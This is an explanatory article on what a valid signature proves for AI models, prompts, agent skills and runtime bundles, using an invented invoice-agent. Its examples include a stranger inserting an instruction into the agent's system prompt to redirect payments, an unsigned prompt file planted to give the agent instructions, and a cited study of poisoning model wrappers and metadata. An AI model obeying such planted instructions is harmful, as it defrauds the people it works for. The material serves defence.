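# What a valid signature proves about AI artefacts and runtime bundles: signature validity, signer authority and content validity

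## What are people asking when they ask whether an AI artefact is properly signed?

A digital signature is a short string of data, computed from a file and a secret key, that lets other people check that the file is still the one the key's holder signed. Software publishers have used signatures for three decades. Microsoft announced Authenticode, its scheme for signing programs, in June 1996, and Debian, a Linux distribution, signs the index from which its users install packages. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes both cases. AI publishers started later. NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with a signature since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. One reason to sign models, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is that the team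 that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that puts it into service.

Someone who asks whether an AI artefact is properly signed may want to know whether the files have changed since a particular key signed them, whether the key's holder was authorised to sign them, or whether the files are any good. A signature check answers only the first question. The other two need evidence from elsewhere, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

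### What people sign

An AI artefact is any file or set of files that goes into an AI system. CoSAI says a single model can consist of weights (the numbers it learned in training), configuration files, tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads) and training logs. Datasets, prompts and tool servers (programs through which a model calls outside functions) are also artefacts, as are agent skills, which are folders of material that an AI agent loads to do a task. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a skill as a directory holding an instruction file, scripts, references and assets, and by default the signature covers the whole directory because a reviewer has to judge all of it.

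A runtime bundle is a package of artefacts and settings that an operator deploys and runs as a unit. Calimero Network's *Verification & Measurement* documents releases of a system that runs inside hardware-protected virtual machines. A release can include a container image (a program packaged with the software it needs), a policy file for each deployment profile, an inventory of components, checksums and signatures.

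An invented bundle called invoice-agent will make the rest concrete. It reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts payments for a person to approve. An accounting-software firm publishes it with four items inside:

- adapter weights, a fairly small file of trained adjustments that the operator loads on top of a general language model
- a system prompt, the text file of standing instructions that the model receives before every invoice
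- a tool-permission file, which lists the functions the agent may call (it may read purchase orders and draft payments, but not release them)
- a container image digest, one line of text that identifies the exact software environment in which the agent runs

### Digests, keys and signatures

That last item depends on a hash function, which takes data of any length and returns a string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-page prompt or many gigabytes of weights. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the United States federal standard, requires an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but as long as nobody can find one, a digest identifies an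 exact sequence of bytes. Changing even a comma in the system prompt changes its digest.

Anyone can compute a digest, so an attacker who replaces the adapter weights on a download site can also replace the digest listed beside them, and the two will match. Kalu and Davis raise this objection to relying on checksums, which verify the content but not its origin.

Signatures deal with origin through a key pair. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Two functions use them:

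- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject

Verify accepts a signature that Sign made with the matching private key over the same message. Without that key, it should be infeasible to produce a signature that Verify accepts for a new message. In most schemes the signer hashes the message first and signs the digest. For a bundle of many files, the signer usually signs a manifest, which lists the files with their digests. The algorithms in the 2023 standard are not expected to withstand attack by a large quantum computer; NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists two newer standards, approved in August 2024, that are intended to. With either kind of algorithm, a valid signature does not identify the person who used the key.

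A public key does not identify its owner. NIST gives the example of someone who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the signatory was the President of the United States. Verify accepts the signature. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement that ties a public key to a named owner and is signed by a certification authority. Checking that signature requires the authority's public key, which may itself depend on another certificate. The chain ends at a trust root, which is a key, certificate or identity that the verifier accepts without further proof. In NVIDIA's instructions, the verifier needs the skill directory, the signature file and an NVIDIA certificate that serves as the trust root. The user has to obtain the right certificate separately, because it cannot be computed from the directory and its signature.

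People may also be asking what the signer meant by signing. *Software attestations*, part of the industry supply-chain security specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), points out that a bare signature on a file might denote who produced it, its fitness for some purpose, or something else. Signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning separately. An attestation is a signed statement that makes the meaning explicit. Its subject is the artefact it concerns, usually identified by digest, and its predicate is the claim about that artefact. The accounting firm might sign an attestation whose subject is the digest of the adapter weights and whose predicate is a score on an invoice-matching test.

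CoSAI attaches the words "as attested by identity A" to every type of claim it describes. The qualification matters, because the signature shows who made the claim and the claim may still be false. (Remote attestation, despite the name, is something else: a hardware-signed report of what software a machine has loaded.)

### Three separate tests

Signature validity, or test V, takes a signature, some bytes and a public key, and passes if Verify accepts them. The result depends only on these inputs, so any two verifiers given the same inputs will get the same answer. A claim that a signature is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the key.

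Test A, signer authority, checks whether a given policy gave the signer the right to sign the artefact for a given purpose at a given time. Changing any of these inputs can change the result. The accounting firm's release team may sign invoice-agent for customers, while its test team may sign only for trial machines. An employee who left in June had authority in May. A bank and a hospital can apply different policies to the same signer and reach different results without either being wrong. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, defines authorization in its collected security terms as the granting of rights. A person or organisation must grant those rights, and the bytes of the file cannot establish that this happened.

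Content validity, test C, checks whether an artefact meets a stated requirement, regardless of who signed it or with which key. The test can't be run until someone states the requirement, and "safe" alone is too vague to be one. For example, invoice-agent could match 95% of test invoices correctly, as its publisher promised, and still release a payment that nobody approved.

A and C therefore need inputs that the signature does not contain. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* describes a procedure that uses some of them. The verifier checks that the system which built the software is on a list of trusted builders, verifies the signature on the build record, and compares the recorded build type and parameters with expected values. Both the list and the expected values have to come from outside the record. The signer cannot supply them in the bundle. If invoice-agent arrived with its own list of people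 entitled to sign it, a stranger could replace that list with one containing only their own name. A test report inside the bundle has a similar problem under C, because it is another claim that somebody has to check.

People who promote signing accept these limits. NVIDIA tells its users, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe," and recommends scanning and a written description of the skill as well. CoSAI excludes performance, fairness and robustness from what a model signature guarantees. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) notes that signed code may still have bugs, and the SLSA specification places code quality and deliberately malicious producers outside its scope.

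### Four versions of invoice-agent

Suppose an operator has a written policy of accepting only the accounting firm's release team as signer for production use. The operator also requires, in writing, that the agent draft payments only to the bank account on the supplier's record and release no payment without a person's approval. The genuine release passes all three tests. Four other versions turn up.

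A colleague opens the system prompt in a text editor, which converts the line endings from Unix to Windows format and so adds an invisible character to every line. The wording is the same and the agent still meets the requirement, but the digest has changed, so V fails. According to NIST, a failed verification permits no inference about whether the data is correct. Test A does not apply, because nobody has signed the altered bytes. Rejecting the bundle is still sensible, since V gives the same result for a changed line ending as for a changed bank account number.

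Next, suppose a stranger downloads the genuine bundle, removes the signature and signs the unchanged files with a new key. V passes under the stranger's public key but not under the firm's. C holds because the bytes are identical to the genuine ones, so an operator who checks with the stranger's key has a bundle that fails only A. Accepting this copy does the operator no immediate harm, but the operator has now accepted a source that may send something different next time.

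The release team then ships a version whose tool-permission file mistakenly lets the agent release payments. The signature verifies and the right people made it, but the version is still faulty.

Finally, a stranger adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to pay every invoice into the stranger's account, and signs the result.

| Version | V: signature validity | A: signer authority | C: content validity |
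|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings changed after signing | Fails | No signer for these bytes | Holds |
| Perfect copy, signed by a stranger | Passes under the stranger's key | Fails | Holds |
| Faulty version, signed by the publisher | Passes under the publisher's key | Passes | Fails |
| Harmful version, signed by a stranger | Passes under the stranger's key | Fails | Fails |

The V column is a poor guide to what the operator should want. The faulty version and the harmful one both pass, and the only bundle that fails works well. Software that checks only V, using whatever key came with the download, would print "verified" for three of the four. Adding A rules out both of the stranger's versions, but the faulty release still passes both checks, as a good one would. Calimero Network distinguishes V from A in its own release checks. It treats a release signed by an unexpected workflow (an automated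 build job) as illegitimate even if the signature is technically valid, and its verification script checks the workflow's identity as well as the signature.

### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and trust

V, A and C are descriptive labels. Standards and papers mostly use other terms, and the same term can mean different things in different documents.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) comes closest to the three-way split in its entry on data integrity. The entry covers whether data values have stayed constant, but not whether the information they represent is correct or their source is trustworthy. Constancy is roughly what V checks, and correctness belongs to C. Trustworthiness of source overlaps with A but isn't the same, since a trustworthy person may have no right to sign a given release. SLSA uses "integrity" more broadly, for protection against tampering or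 unauthorised modification at any stage of the software's life, and judging whether a modification is unauthorised requires some of A.

Authenticity usually means that the claimed publisher produced the artefact. Establishing this requires V and a reliable link from the key to a name, but it doesn't show that the publisher was entitled to sign. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) says the verifier must check that a signature is valid for the artefact and that it corresponds to an expected signer. The second check partly addresses A, because someone had to decide which signer to expect.

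Provenance is the most loosely used of these terms. Kalu and Davis use "signature-backed provenance" to mean authenticity plus integrity. For CoSAI, provenance means that the artefact's lifecycle can be traced, down to the process and inputs that produced it. In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), ten practitioners from nine organisations held that signing alone is strong enough to guarantee provenance. They have a fair case in Kalu and Davis's narrower sense, provided they know whose key it is, but not in CoSAI's, because a signature on invoice-agent's adapter weights contains nothing about the invoices used to train them. A signed provenance record can contain that information. V and A then apply to the record's signature, and whether the record is true is a C question.

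NIST distinguishes verification, the mathematical check, from validation, which adds assurances about the signatory's identity, the soundness of the public key and possession of the private key at the time of signing. A signature can therefore pass verification without being valid in NIST's sense. V corresponds only to verification. Validation establishes more than V, but it does not establish A. A certificate, as NIST defines it, names an owner with authority to use the key pair, which does not show that the owner has authority to sign invoice-agent with it.

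Under CoSAI's approach, the consumer of a model decides whether to trust an identity before checking its signature, and reduces that trust later if the author turns out to have made a false claim. CoSAI also says that a consumer can believe the information in an attestation once the signature proves valid. This is justified only to the extent that the consumer already had good reason to trust the claimant on that subject.

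## What does a signature check compute, and which files does it cover?

Test V takes a single sequence of bytes, but invoice-agent is a folder of four files, and a large model may have many more. The publisher has to convert the folder into one sequence of bytes before signing it, and the operator has to repeat that conversion exactly before checking the signature. In June 2025, OpenSSF settled on a common format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the set with its digest and carries one signature over the whole list.

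A publisher could instead sign each file separately, or pack everything into one archive and sign that. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes problems with both. With separate signatures, someone can mix files from different releases, and every signature will still verify. An operator could end up with this month's adapter weights and last year's tool-permission file, a combination the accounting firm never published. With a single archive, the publisher has to sign and redistribute many gigabytes after a one-line change to a configuration file, and a device that needs only one file has to download and check all of them.

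### Signing the folder

The reference software for OMS comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that issues short-lived signing certificates and records signing events in a public log. Sigstore still classes the October release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha software.

According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the signing software starts by computing a digest of each file, using SHA-256 by default. A publisher can choose BLAKE2 or BLAKE3 instead, or split large files into 1 GB shards and hash several at once. The software skips files that belong to the version-control system Git, and it stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (an entry that only points to another location), unless the publisher has allowed such links.

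The result is the manifest. A real SHA-256 digest takes 64 characters to write out in hexadecimal, so invoice-agent gets invented ones of four:

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| adapter.safetensors | 9c1e |
| image.txt | 0a68 |
| system_prompt.txt | 47b0 |
| tools.json | d2f3 |

Next, the signer writes the manifest in canonical form, an agreed way of writing it. Otherwise, two people could list the same four files in different orders and get different bytes to sign. CoSAI suggests then computing a root hash, a single digest for the whole collection, so that other documents can refer to the model by one short value. In this example, invoice-agent's root hash is e5b7.

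The signer then wraps the manifest in a statement. in-toto, an open-source project for recording how people build software, defines the format, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives it four fields. For invoice-agent they would hold:

- _type: an identifier for this version of the statement format
- subject: the name invoice-agent and the digest e5b7
- predicateType: an identifier meaning "OMS model signature"
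- predicate: the four rows of the manifest and the hashing method

Published descriptions differ on which field holds the file paths and digests. Sigstore describes the subject field as a list of them. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a tutorial by hsiangjenli, has a list of resources in the predicate and a separate global digest. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a discussion on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean describes the subject as the root hash. The example follows the last two descriptions. The signature covers every path and digest in either layout, but software has to look for the file list in the right field.

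### The exact bytes under the signature

The statement is a piece of JSON, a common text format for structured data. The signer places it in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which SLSA recommends using together with in-toto statements. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines the signature as

Sign(PAE(type, body))

with the signer's private key understood. The body is the statement and the type is a short string that identifies how to interpret it. PAE stands for pre-authentication encoding. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the definition:

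PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(body) + SP + body

The plus sign joins strings end to end, SP is one space, and LEN is a length in bytes, written as an ordinary decimal number. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, the documentation for a commercial product that uses the same envelope, gives the type string for in-toto statements as application/vnd.in-toto+json, which is 28 bytes long. If invoice-agent's statement is 742 bytes long, the signer signs

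DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 742 (then the 742 bytes of the statement)

The prefix, with its spaces, takes 43 bytes, so the signature covers 785.

The lengths prevent ambiguity. If the signer joined only the type and body, a type of "ab" with a body of "c" would give the same bytes as a type of "a" with a body of "bc", and one signature would fit both. With lengths, the encodings are "DSSEv1 2 ab 1 c" and "DSSEv1 1 a 2 bc". Because the signature also covers the type, nobody can reuse a signature on an in-toto statement for the same bytes relabelled as another kind of document.

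The envelope carries the statement in Base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as plain characters. The verifier decodes it to get the exact bytes that the signer used, so it does not have to reconstruct the JSON with identical spacing. Two programs could still take different digests from one validly signed manifest if a field name appears twice, because some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed protocol for signed records of AI decisions, requires verifiers to reject any JSON object with a repeated field name before parsing it.

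Finally, the signer stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, together with what Red Hat calls verification material. This is the public key or a certificate chain if the signer has an ordinary key pair, or a short-lived certificate and details of the log entry if they use Sigstore's own service. The bundle is a single file, named model.sig by default and stored beside the model. Signing does not change the other files.

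### Checking it, in order

Once the operator has settled which signer to accept, which is a matter for test A, the computation goes like this, as Sigstore and hsiangjenli describe it:

1. Read the bundle and take out the envelope.
2. Rebuild the PAE from the type and the statement, and run Verify on it with the accepted key.
3. Take the manifest out of the statement.
4. Hash the files on disk with the same method that the signer used.
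5. Compare every result with its entry in the manifest, and compare the root hash.

Until step 2 succeeds, the manifest is an unverified list that came with the download, so its digests can't be used as evidence. Step 4 must use the same settings as the signer. A verifier who hashes 1 GB shards and compares the results with whole-file digests will get mismatches even when the files are intact.

When the colleague's text editor changes the line endings in the system prompt, the bundle itself is untouched and step 2 succeeds. At step 4 the prompt hashes to, say, b81c, where the manifest has 47b0, and the check fails at step 5. Red Hat's engineers demonstrated a similar failure with IBM's Granite 3.2 2B Instruct model. They signed the downloaded folder, verified it, deleted config.json and verified again. The second verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

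The wording of that error is a little misleading, because the comparison with the files failed while the signature over the manifest was still valid. Software that stopped after step 2 would have reported a valid signature on a folder with a missing file. V as defined here requires all five steps because the question is about the bytes the operator actually has.

NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically checks the checksums of files it downloads, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes verifying the OMS signature as a separate step that the user performs with other tools. NIM can therefore start without errors even if no one has verified the signature.

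### What coverage means

A signature covers a file if changing the file would make the check fail. Coverage therefore depends on both the manifest and the verifier's settings, so two operators can check the same signature and protect different sets of files.

Under strict checking, the folder must match the manifest exactly. This kind of check is a closed-world inventory, which rejects every unlisted file as well as every listed file that differs. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models tell users to check that they have not added, removed or modified any files before running the command. The command excludes two Git entries by name.

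A strict check fails when a program leaves caches or logs in the folder, or someone saves a note there, even if the model is unchanged. A verifier can ignore these unsigned files by hashing only the paths in the manifest. Sigstore's hashing function accepts a list of files for this purpose.

The risk of ignoring unsigned files depends on which files the agent loads. Suppose that invoice-agent's software also reads a file named system_prompt.local.txt, if there is one, so that customers can add house rules. The accounting firm doesn't ship such a file and the manifest doesn't list one, so anyone who can write to the folder can give the agent instructions by creating it. A strict check would then fail because of the unlisted file, but a check that ignores unsigned files would find four correct digests and pass, even though the agent will follow the instructions in the fifth file.

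Checking only some of the signed files is safer than ignoring unsigned ones. For example, CoSAI describes a model hub that offers the same model in several file formats, where a user who loads one format needs only the digests for that format. This works as long as the program opens only the files that passed. CoSAI also suggests that hubs reject uploads containing components missing from the manifest, so that those components never reach the user.

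The signed set has to leave out the signature file, which cannot contain its own digest because adding the digest would change the file. In a December 2025 pull request (a proposed code change), ralphbean (2025) also excluded three kinds of attestation file by default, so that people could add new attestations over a model's life without breaking the original signature. The reasoning is good, provided that each attestation has its own signature and only a verifier reads these files. The exclusion goes by file name, so if a program took settings from a file with one of those names, the signature would not cover those settings.

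Coverage is also limited when a signed file refers to something stored elsewhere, because the signature covers only the text of the reference. The one line in invoice-agent's image.txt is a digest, so signing it also fixes the container image. If the registry (the server that stores container images) supplies different software, the operator's machine can reject it. If the firm had written a tag such as invoice-runtime:stable, the signature would not fix the image, because a tag is a label that the registry can later point at another image. The text and its digest, 0a68, would stay the same, and the operator would run new software under an old signature. According to Sigstore's documentation, its container-signing tool, cosign, deals with this by putting the digest of the image's own manifest in the signed payload beside the human-readable name.

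| What changes | Strict check | Unsigned files ignored |
|---|---|---|
| A listed file's contents | Fails | Fails |
| Someone deletes a listed file | Fails | Fails |
| Someone adds a file | Fails | Passes |
| A file on the verifier's list of exclusions | Passes | Passes |
| The image behind a tag in a listed file | Passes | Passes |

invoice-agent has one more gap of this kind, because the general language model that its adapter needs is not in the folder. Unless one of the four files gives that model's digest, an operator could load the signed adapter on altered base weights and every check would pass.

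### When the signature covers only the weights

The files that publishers leave unsigned tend to be small text files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, argue that signing and hashing usually protect weights and containers, while prompt templates, wrappers and configuration files remain open to editing. A wrapper is code that assembles the prompt before the model runs and can reformat the answer afterwards. It often reads its settings from a separate metadata file.

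Their August 2026 paper examines whether someone can change what users see by altering only the wrapper and the metadata. The attacker in their scenario is a developer who takes a sound model, changes those two text files and uploads the package to a public platform. This attacker cannot modify the weights or the training data, or run arbitrary code on the victim's machine.

The experiment had four conditions. One used a clean wrapper with clean metadata. In another, the metadata alone triggered a change in the output, and in another, the wrapper alone did. In the last condition, which gives the paper its title, the output changed only when the wrapper and the metadata matched. The experiment covered fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models, five recent and ten added for wider coverage. Some ran from downloaded weights and others through a company's interface.

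The clean pair gave normal output, and the other three conditions produced the altered output. The triggers in a single file were easy to find by inspection. The split version was harder to find because neither file looks suspicious on its own.

Testing fifteen models adds little evidence, because the alteration happens in ordinary program code after the model has answered, and there is little reason to expect the choice of model to matter. The split version also needs a secret value that is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it when the system runs. An attacker would therefore need some influence over the victim's deployment as well as the download, which narrows the threat considerably. Neither point affects the result about coverage. The weights were identical in all four conditions, so a signature over the weights alone would have verified in all four.

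Arif and colleagues assessed defences including Sigstore signing, metadata inspection, wrapper scanners and a prompt filter called PromptShield. They propose a further layer that verifies the wrapper at run time and records what it did. Including the wrapper and the metadata in the signed manifest is simpler and already helps against outsiders, because any edit after signing changes a digest, and the verifier doesn't have to recognise the edit as malicious. In invoice-agent, the wrapper code sits in the container image, which image.txt identifies by digest. But the attacker in the paper is the developer, who could sign the altered package. Signature validity (V) would pass under the developer's key, and the operator would need to check signer authority (A) or content validity (C) to catch the alteration.

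### A key that arrives with the bundle

A Sigstore bundle can contain the public key, so a carelessly written program could use that key to check the signature in the same bundle and report success. This shows only that the bundle's contents are consistent with each other. The harmful version of invoice-agent that a stranger signed would pass this check, because the stranger made all the parts.

Abak builds this limit into AIREP's grades of assurance. A record with a sound structure and consistent hashes gets only the lowest grade, because an attacker can fabricate a whole series of them. The next grade requires a key that the verifier has accepted independently, so a key that the producer declares inside the record does not qualify. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, lets a verifier report a record as intact but not trusted, which is more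 useful than "verified" when the signer is unknown.

Sigstore's library avoids the mistake by having no default verification settings, on the view that no sensible default exists. A program can sign a model without choosing any settings, but to verify one it must supply a public key, a root certificate, or the signer's expected identity together with the service that confirms it.

### Labels outside the signature

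A signature usually comes with a few labels, such as the name of the algorithm or an identifier for the key. They help a verifier who holds several keys. In many formats the labels are outside the signed bytes, so anyone who handles the file can change them without invalidating the signature.

An algorithm label is dangerous if the software uses it to choose the verification method. Besides signatures, many systems support message authentication codes, which use one shared secret both to create a code and to check it. If a verifier holds the accounting firm's public key and chooses its method from the label, an attacker can change the label from a signature algorithm to an authentication code. The software then uses the public key as the shared secret. Because that key is public, the attacker can compute a code that passes.

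The remedy is to settle the verification method before opening the file. In AIREP, the algorithm field is for information only. Abak has the verifier take both the algorithm and the key from its own records. If the field disagrees, the verifier may attach a warning, but it never tries another algorithm. An earlier version of the protocol left the algorithm field open and accepted authentication codes, but the current one allows only Ed25519 signatures. *DSSE Protocol* similarly lists the key identifier as optional and unauthenticated, so it is suitable only for narrowing down which key to try.

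The hashing method in invoice-agent's statement is safer because it is inside the 785 bytes that the firm signed, so an outsider cannot alter it. The operator should still refuse a weak hash function, even if the signer chose it.

### Between the check and the load

A signature check covers only the bytes that the verifier read. If the agent later reads the file again from the same path, it may get different bytes. For example, if an operator verifies invoice-agent at nine in the morning and starts it at noon, a person or program with write access could replace tools.json in between. The result would still be correct for the original file, but it would not cover the replacement.

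CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again immediately before loading it from disk into memory. OpenSSF calls for a check every time someone uses the model, including as an input to another model. Both practices shorten the gap between check and use. For a small file, the operator can close the gap by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and giving the same copy to the agent. This adds almost no overhead for invoice-agent's prompt and permission file.

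Model weights are harder to sign and verify because of their size. Sigstore expects hashing to be the slowest part of both steps, taking time proportional to the size of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took 34 seconds to save to disk and up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the algorithm. If each parameter takes four bytes, the model is about 6.4 GB and the slowest algorithm hashed roughly 250 MB a second. At that speed, a 140 GB model would take more than nine minutes to hash, and an operator who restarts servers throughout the day would be tempted to skip the check.

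A second difficulty with large models is that some systems load weights from storage directly into the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model, bypassing the main processor. Ordinary signing software runs on the main processor, so it needs a separate copy of the weights in ordinary memory. Making that copy adds an extra step, and the software then checks that copy instead of the one the GPU will use.

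Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU as they arrive. Common hash functions process a file in sequence, with each step needing the previous result, but a GPU is fast only when it can do thousands of things at once. Gan and Ghodsi therefore use constructions that divide the work. In a Merkle tree, the GPU hashes many blocks independently, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. In a lattice hash, it adds the blocks' digests together. Addition gives the same total in any order, so each block's digest must also depend on the block's position, or an attacker could rearrange the blocks unnoticed. Both methods produce a different final value from a plain SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the operator can use Sentry's method to check the signature only if the publisher signed with it.

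Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer of a model, which helps when someone has fine-tuned only a few layers. For datasets, it attaches a digest to each item, because training programs shuffle the data and one batch may contain items from several publishers.

Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry was up to 269 times faster for models, and up to 180 times faster for datasets, than a baseline running on the main processor. These ratios depend heavily on which GPU and main processor are compared. Sentry uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so it could not run on other makers' chips without changes.

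The design covers tampering in transit, on the hub and on the user's disk, at any time before the weights reach GPU memory. It assumes that the machine running the check is secure. An intruder who controls that machine could replace the verification software with a program that always reports success. To rely less on this assumption, Gan and Ghodsi point to GPU-based secure enclaves, which are areas of hardware that isolate a computation from the rest of the machine.

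## How does a verifier decide whether the signer was authorised?

Each check in the previous section started from an accepted key, and somebody had to choose that key. To treat a signature on invoice-agent as the accounting firm's approval, the operator needs evidence for three links:

- from key to identity: the key belongs to the firm's release team
- from identity to permission: the firm lets that team sign releases for production
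- from permission to artefact and time: the permission covers this bundle and was in force when the team signed it

Signing tools mostly help with the link from key to identity. The other two links depend on people's decisions, which a verifier can use only if someone has written them down.

### From a key to an identity

In the oldest arrangement, the signer keeps one long-lived private key and publishes the matching public key, often on a key server. PGP, a signing and encryption program from 1991, works this way. Many key servers accept a key under any name, so the name is unverified until someone confirms the key with its owner by another route.

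Even finding the signer's public key can be hard. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, tried eight key servers and found four that worked reliably. They could not find a public key for 23.4% of the 2023 signatures on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing AI models, collects its users' PGP keys but does not publish them, so outsiders see only the site's "verified" label. It declined the researchers' request for access to the keys.

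With a certificate authority, verifiers do not have to confirm each key themselves, but the signer must still protect a private key for as long as the certificate lasts. When Google proposed Sigstore for AI models in 2023, it said that producers have to manage and rotate keys, set up infrastructure for verification and teach their users to verify, and that secrets often leak in the process.

Sigstore's keyless signing removes the long-lived key. It works like this:

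1. The signing software creates a new key pair for a single signature.
2. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as a company's sign-on service. The provider issues an identity token, a short signed statement of who has logged in. An automated build job can get a token from the platform that runs it.
3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity for a short time, which Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes as enough to sign one model.
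4. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. It enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and keeps proof of the entry with the model.

Signing uses a key that nobody has to look after. The certificate will normally have expired by the time anyone verifies the model, but this is harmless because the log entry is evidence that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

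The verifier now has to trust the identity provider, Fulcio and the log. Anyone who can log in as the release team can get a certificate in its name. Fulcio's public service accepts only identity providers on a set list. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes a service that accepts any provider, replaces certificates with identity tokens and generates the temporary keys itself. Existing verification software would need changes because it is written for certificates, and users would have to trust the service not to misuse the keys it generates.

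### Naming the signer in advance

A certificate gives the verifier a name, which is useful only if the verifier knows which name to expect. Accepting signatures only from a signer named in advance is called identity pinning. For example, IBM's instructions for its Granite models give the user a command that specifies the signature file, the expected identity (the e-mail address Granite.Preview at IBM's domain) and the identity provider that must have confirmed it (IBM's sign-on service). IBM still calls the feature experimental.

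The provider is part of the identity. If the command named only the e-mail address, one careless provider among those Fulcio accepts could confirm that address for somebody else. Capitalisation can matter too. IBM writes the address in lower case in its text but with capitals in the command, and software that compares the two character by character would treat them as different signers.

Suppose the operator of invoice-agent sets the expected identity to a pattern that matches anything. A stranger logs in with a free email account, gets a genuine certificate for it, signs the harmful version of the bundle and records the signature in the log. Verification succeeds because the signature is valid, the certificate comes from the right certificate authority and the log entry exists. The operator learns only that somebody with an account signed these bytes. The check doesn't test whether the signer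 was authorised, because any account holder would pass it.

Narrower patterns are useful, but a carelessly written one can still accept the wrong signer. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory of AI agents and a policy that compares the name in the certificate with an expected publisher pattern and can also require a particular issuer. If the accounting firm's account on a code-hosting site were called invoicefirm, a pattern that accepted any name beginning with "invoicefirm" would also accept invoicefirm-tools, which anyone could register.

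Pins can also be too strict. When a build job on GitHub signs, its certificate names the code repository, the workflow file that defines the job, and the branch or tag (a version label) from which the job ran. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied 165 packages on PyPI and npm (the main JavaScript registry) with at least two keyless-signed releases. Pinning the full name would have set off an alert for 125 of them (75.8%), because many projects sign each release from a new tag. Ignoring the branch and tag cut the share to 13.9%.

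Pinning the full name triggers an alert at most releases, and an operator who gets that many alerts will soon stop reading them. Dropping the branch loses some information, since some projects maintain older versions on separate branches. Santos-Grueiro suggests pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

These pins came from each package's own history, a method called trust on first use. It detects a change of signer, but if the first release came from an impostor, the verifier will accept the impostor's later releases and reject the real publisher's. IBM's users get the expected identity from IBM's website instead, which is better as long as the website is genuine.

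### Where permission is written down

The simplest record of who may sign is an allowlist. The operator's list might have one line, which allows a particular address, confirmed by a particular provider, to sign invoice-agent for production. According to CoSAI, such a list belongs in the organisation's deployment policy, which can also contain rules unrelated to signers, such as a ban on models in the pickle format.

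An allowlist also has to distinguish between roles in the same firm. CoSAI recommends one attestation when training ends and another at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. If the operator's list included the training job's identity, a model the firm had trained but rejected would pass.

Registries keep similar lists. On npm and PyPI, a maintainer can register a build workflow as a package's trusted publisher, and the registry accepts uploads from that workflow without a password or a stored token. The registry checks the permission at upload, and anyone who later installs the package relies on that check.

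SLSA's expectations concern how the publisher made the artefact. The verifier checks that the signed provenance comes from a trusted builder and matches an expected source repository. Both checks are necessary because anyone may copy a public project, add a harmful line and run the copy through the same build service, which will then sign accurate provenance for it. The copy would pass the builder check and fail only the repository check. SLSA assumes an attacker who can start a build and publish to the registry but cannot write to the genuine repository, and the expectations are meant to stop that attacker. The Janssen Project, which makes open-source identity software, provides commands in its *SLSA verification* that already specify the expected repository and the exact version tag.

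SLSA's build levels grade how hard it is to falsify the provenance. At Build Level 1 the provenance exists, but the producer may have written it by hand. At Level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. Descriptions with a Level 4, including the one in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), follow the scheme that SLSA used before version 1.0. A high level gives the verifier more reason to believe that the artefact came from the repository named in the provenance, but the verifier still needs another source for which repository to expect.

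Anyone who can edit the expectations can authorise anything. An early SLSA draft listed three ways for SLSA users to control these edits: require approval from two authorised people at the producer, require approval from the consumer, or forbid changes.

An in-toto layout specifies who may sign for each step of production. The project's owner signs the layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files each step may take in and put out. For invoice-agent, the layout might let the training job sign for training, the test team for evaluation and the release team for packaging. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the digests of its inputs and outputs. The verifier checks the signatures against the layout and confirms that the adapter weights used in packaging are the ones produced by training. It would reject an evaluation record signed by the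 release team, even if the signature was valid, because the layout assigns that step to the test team.

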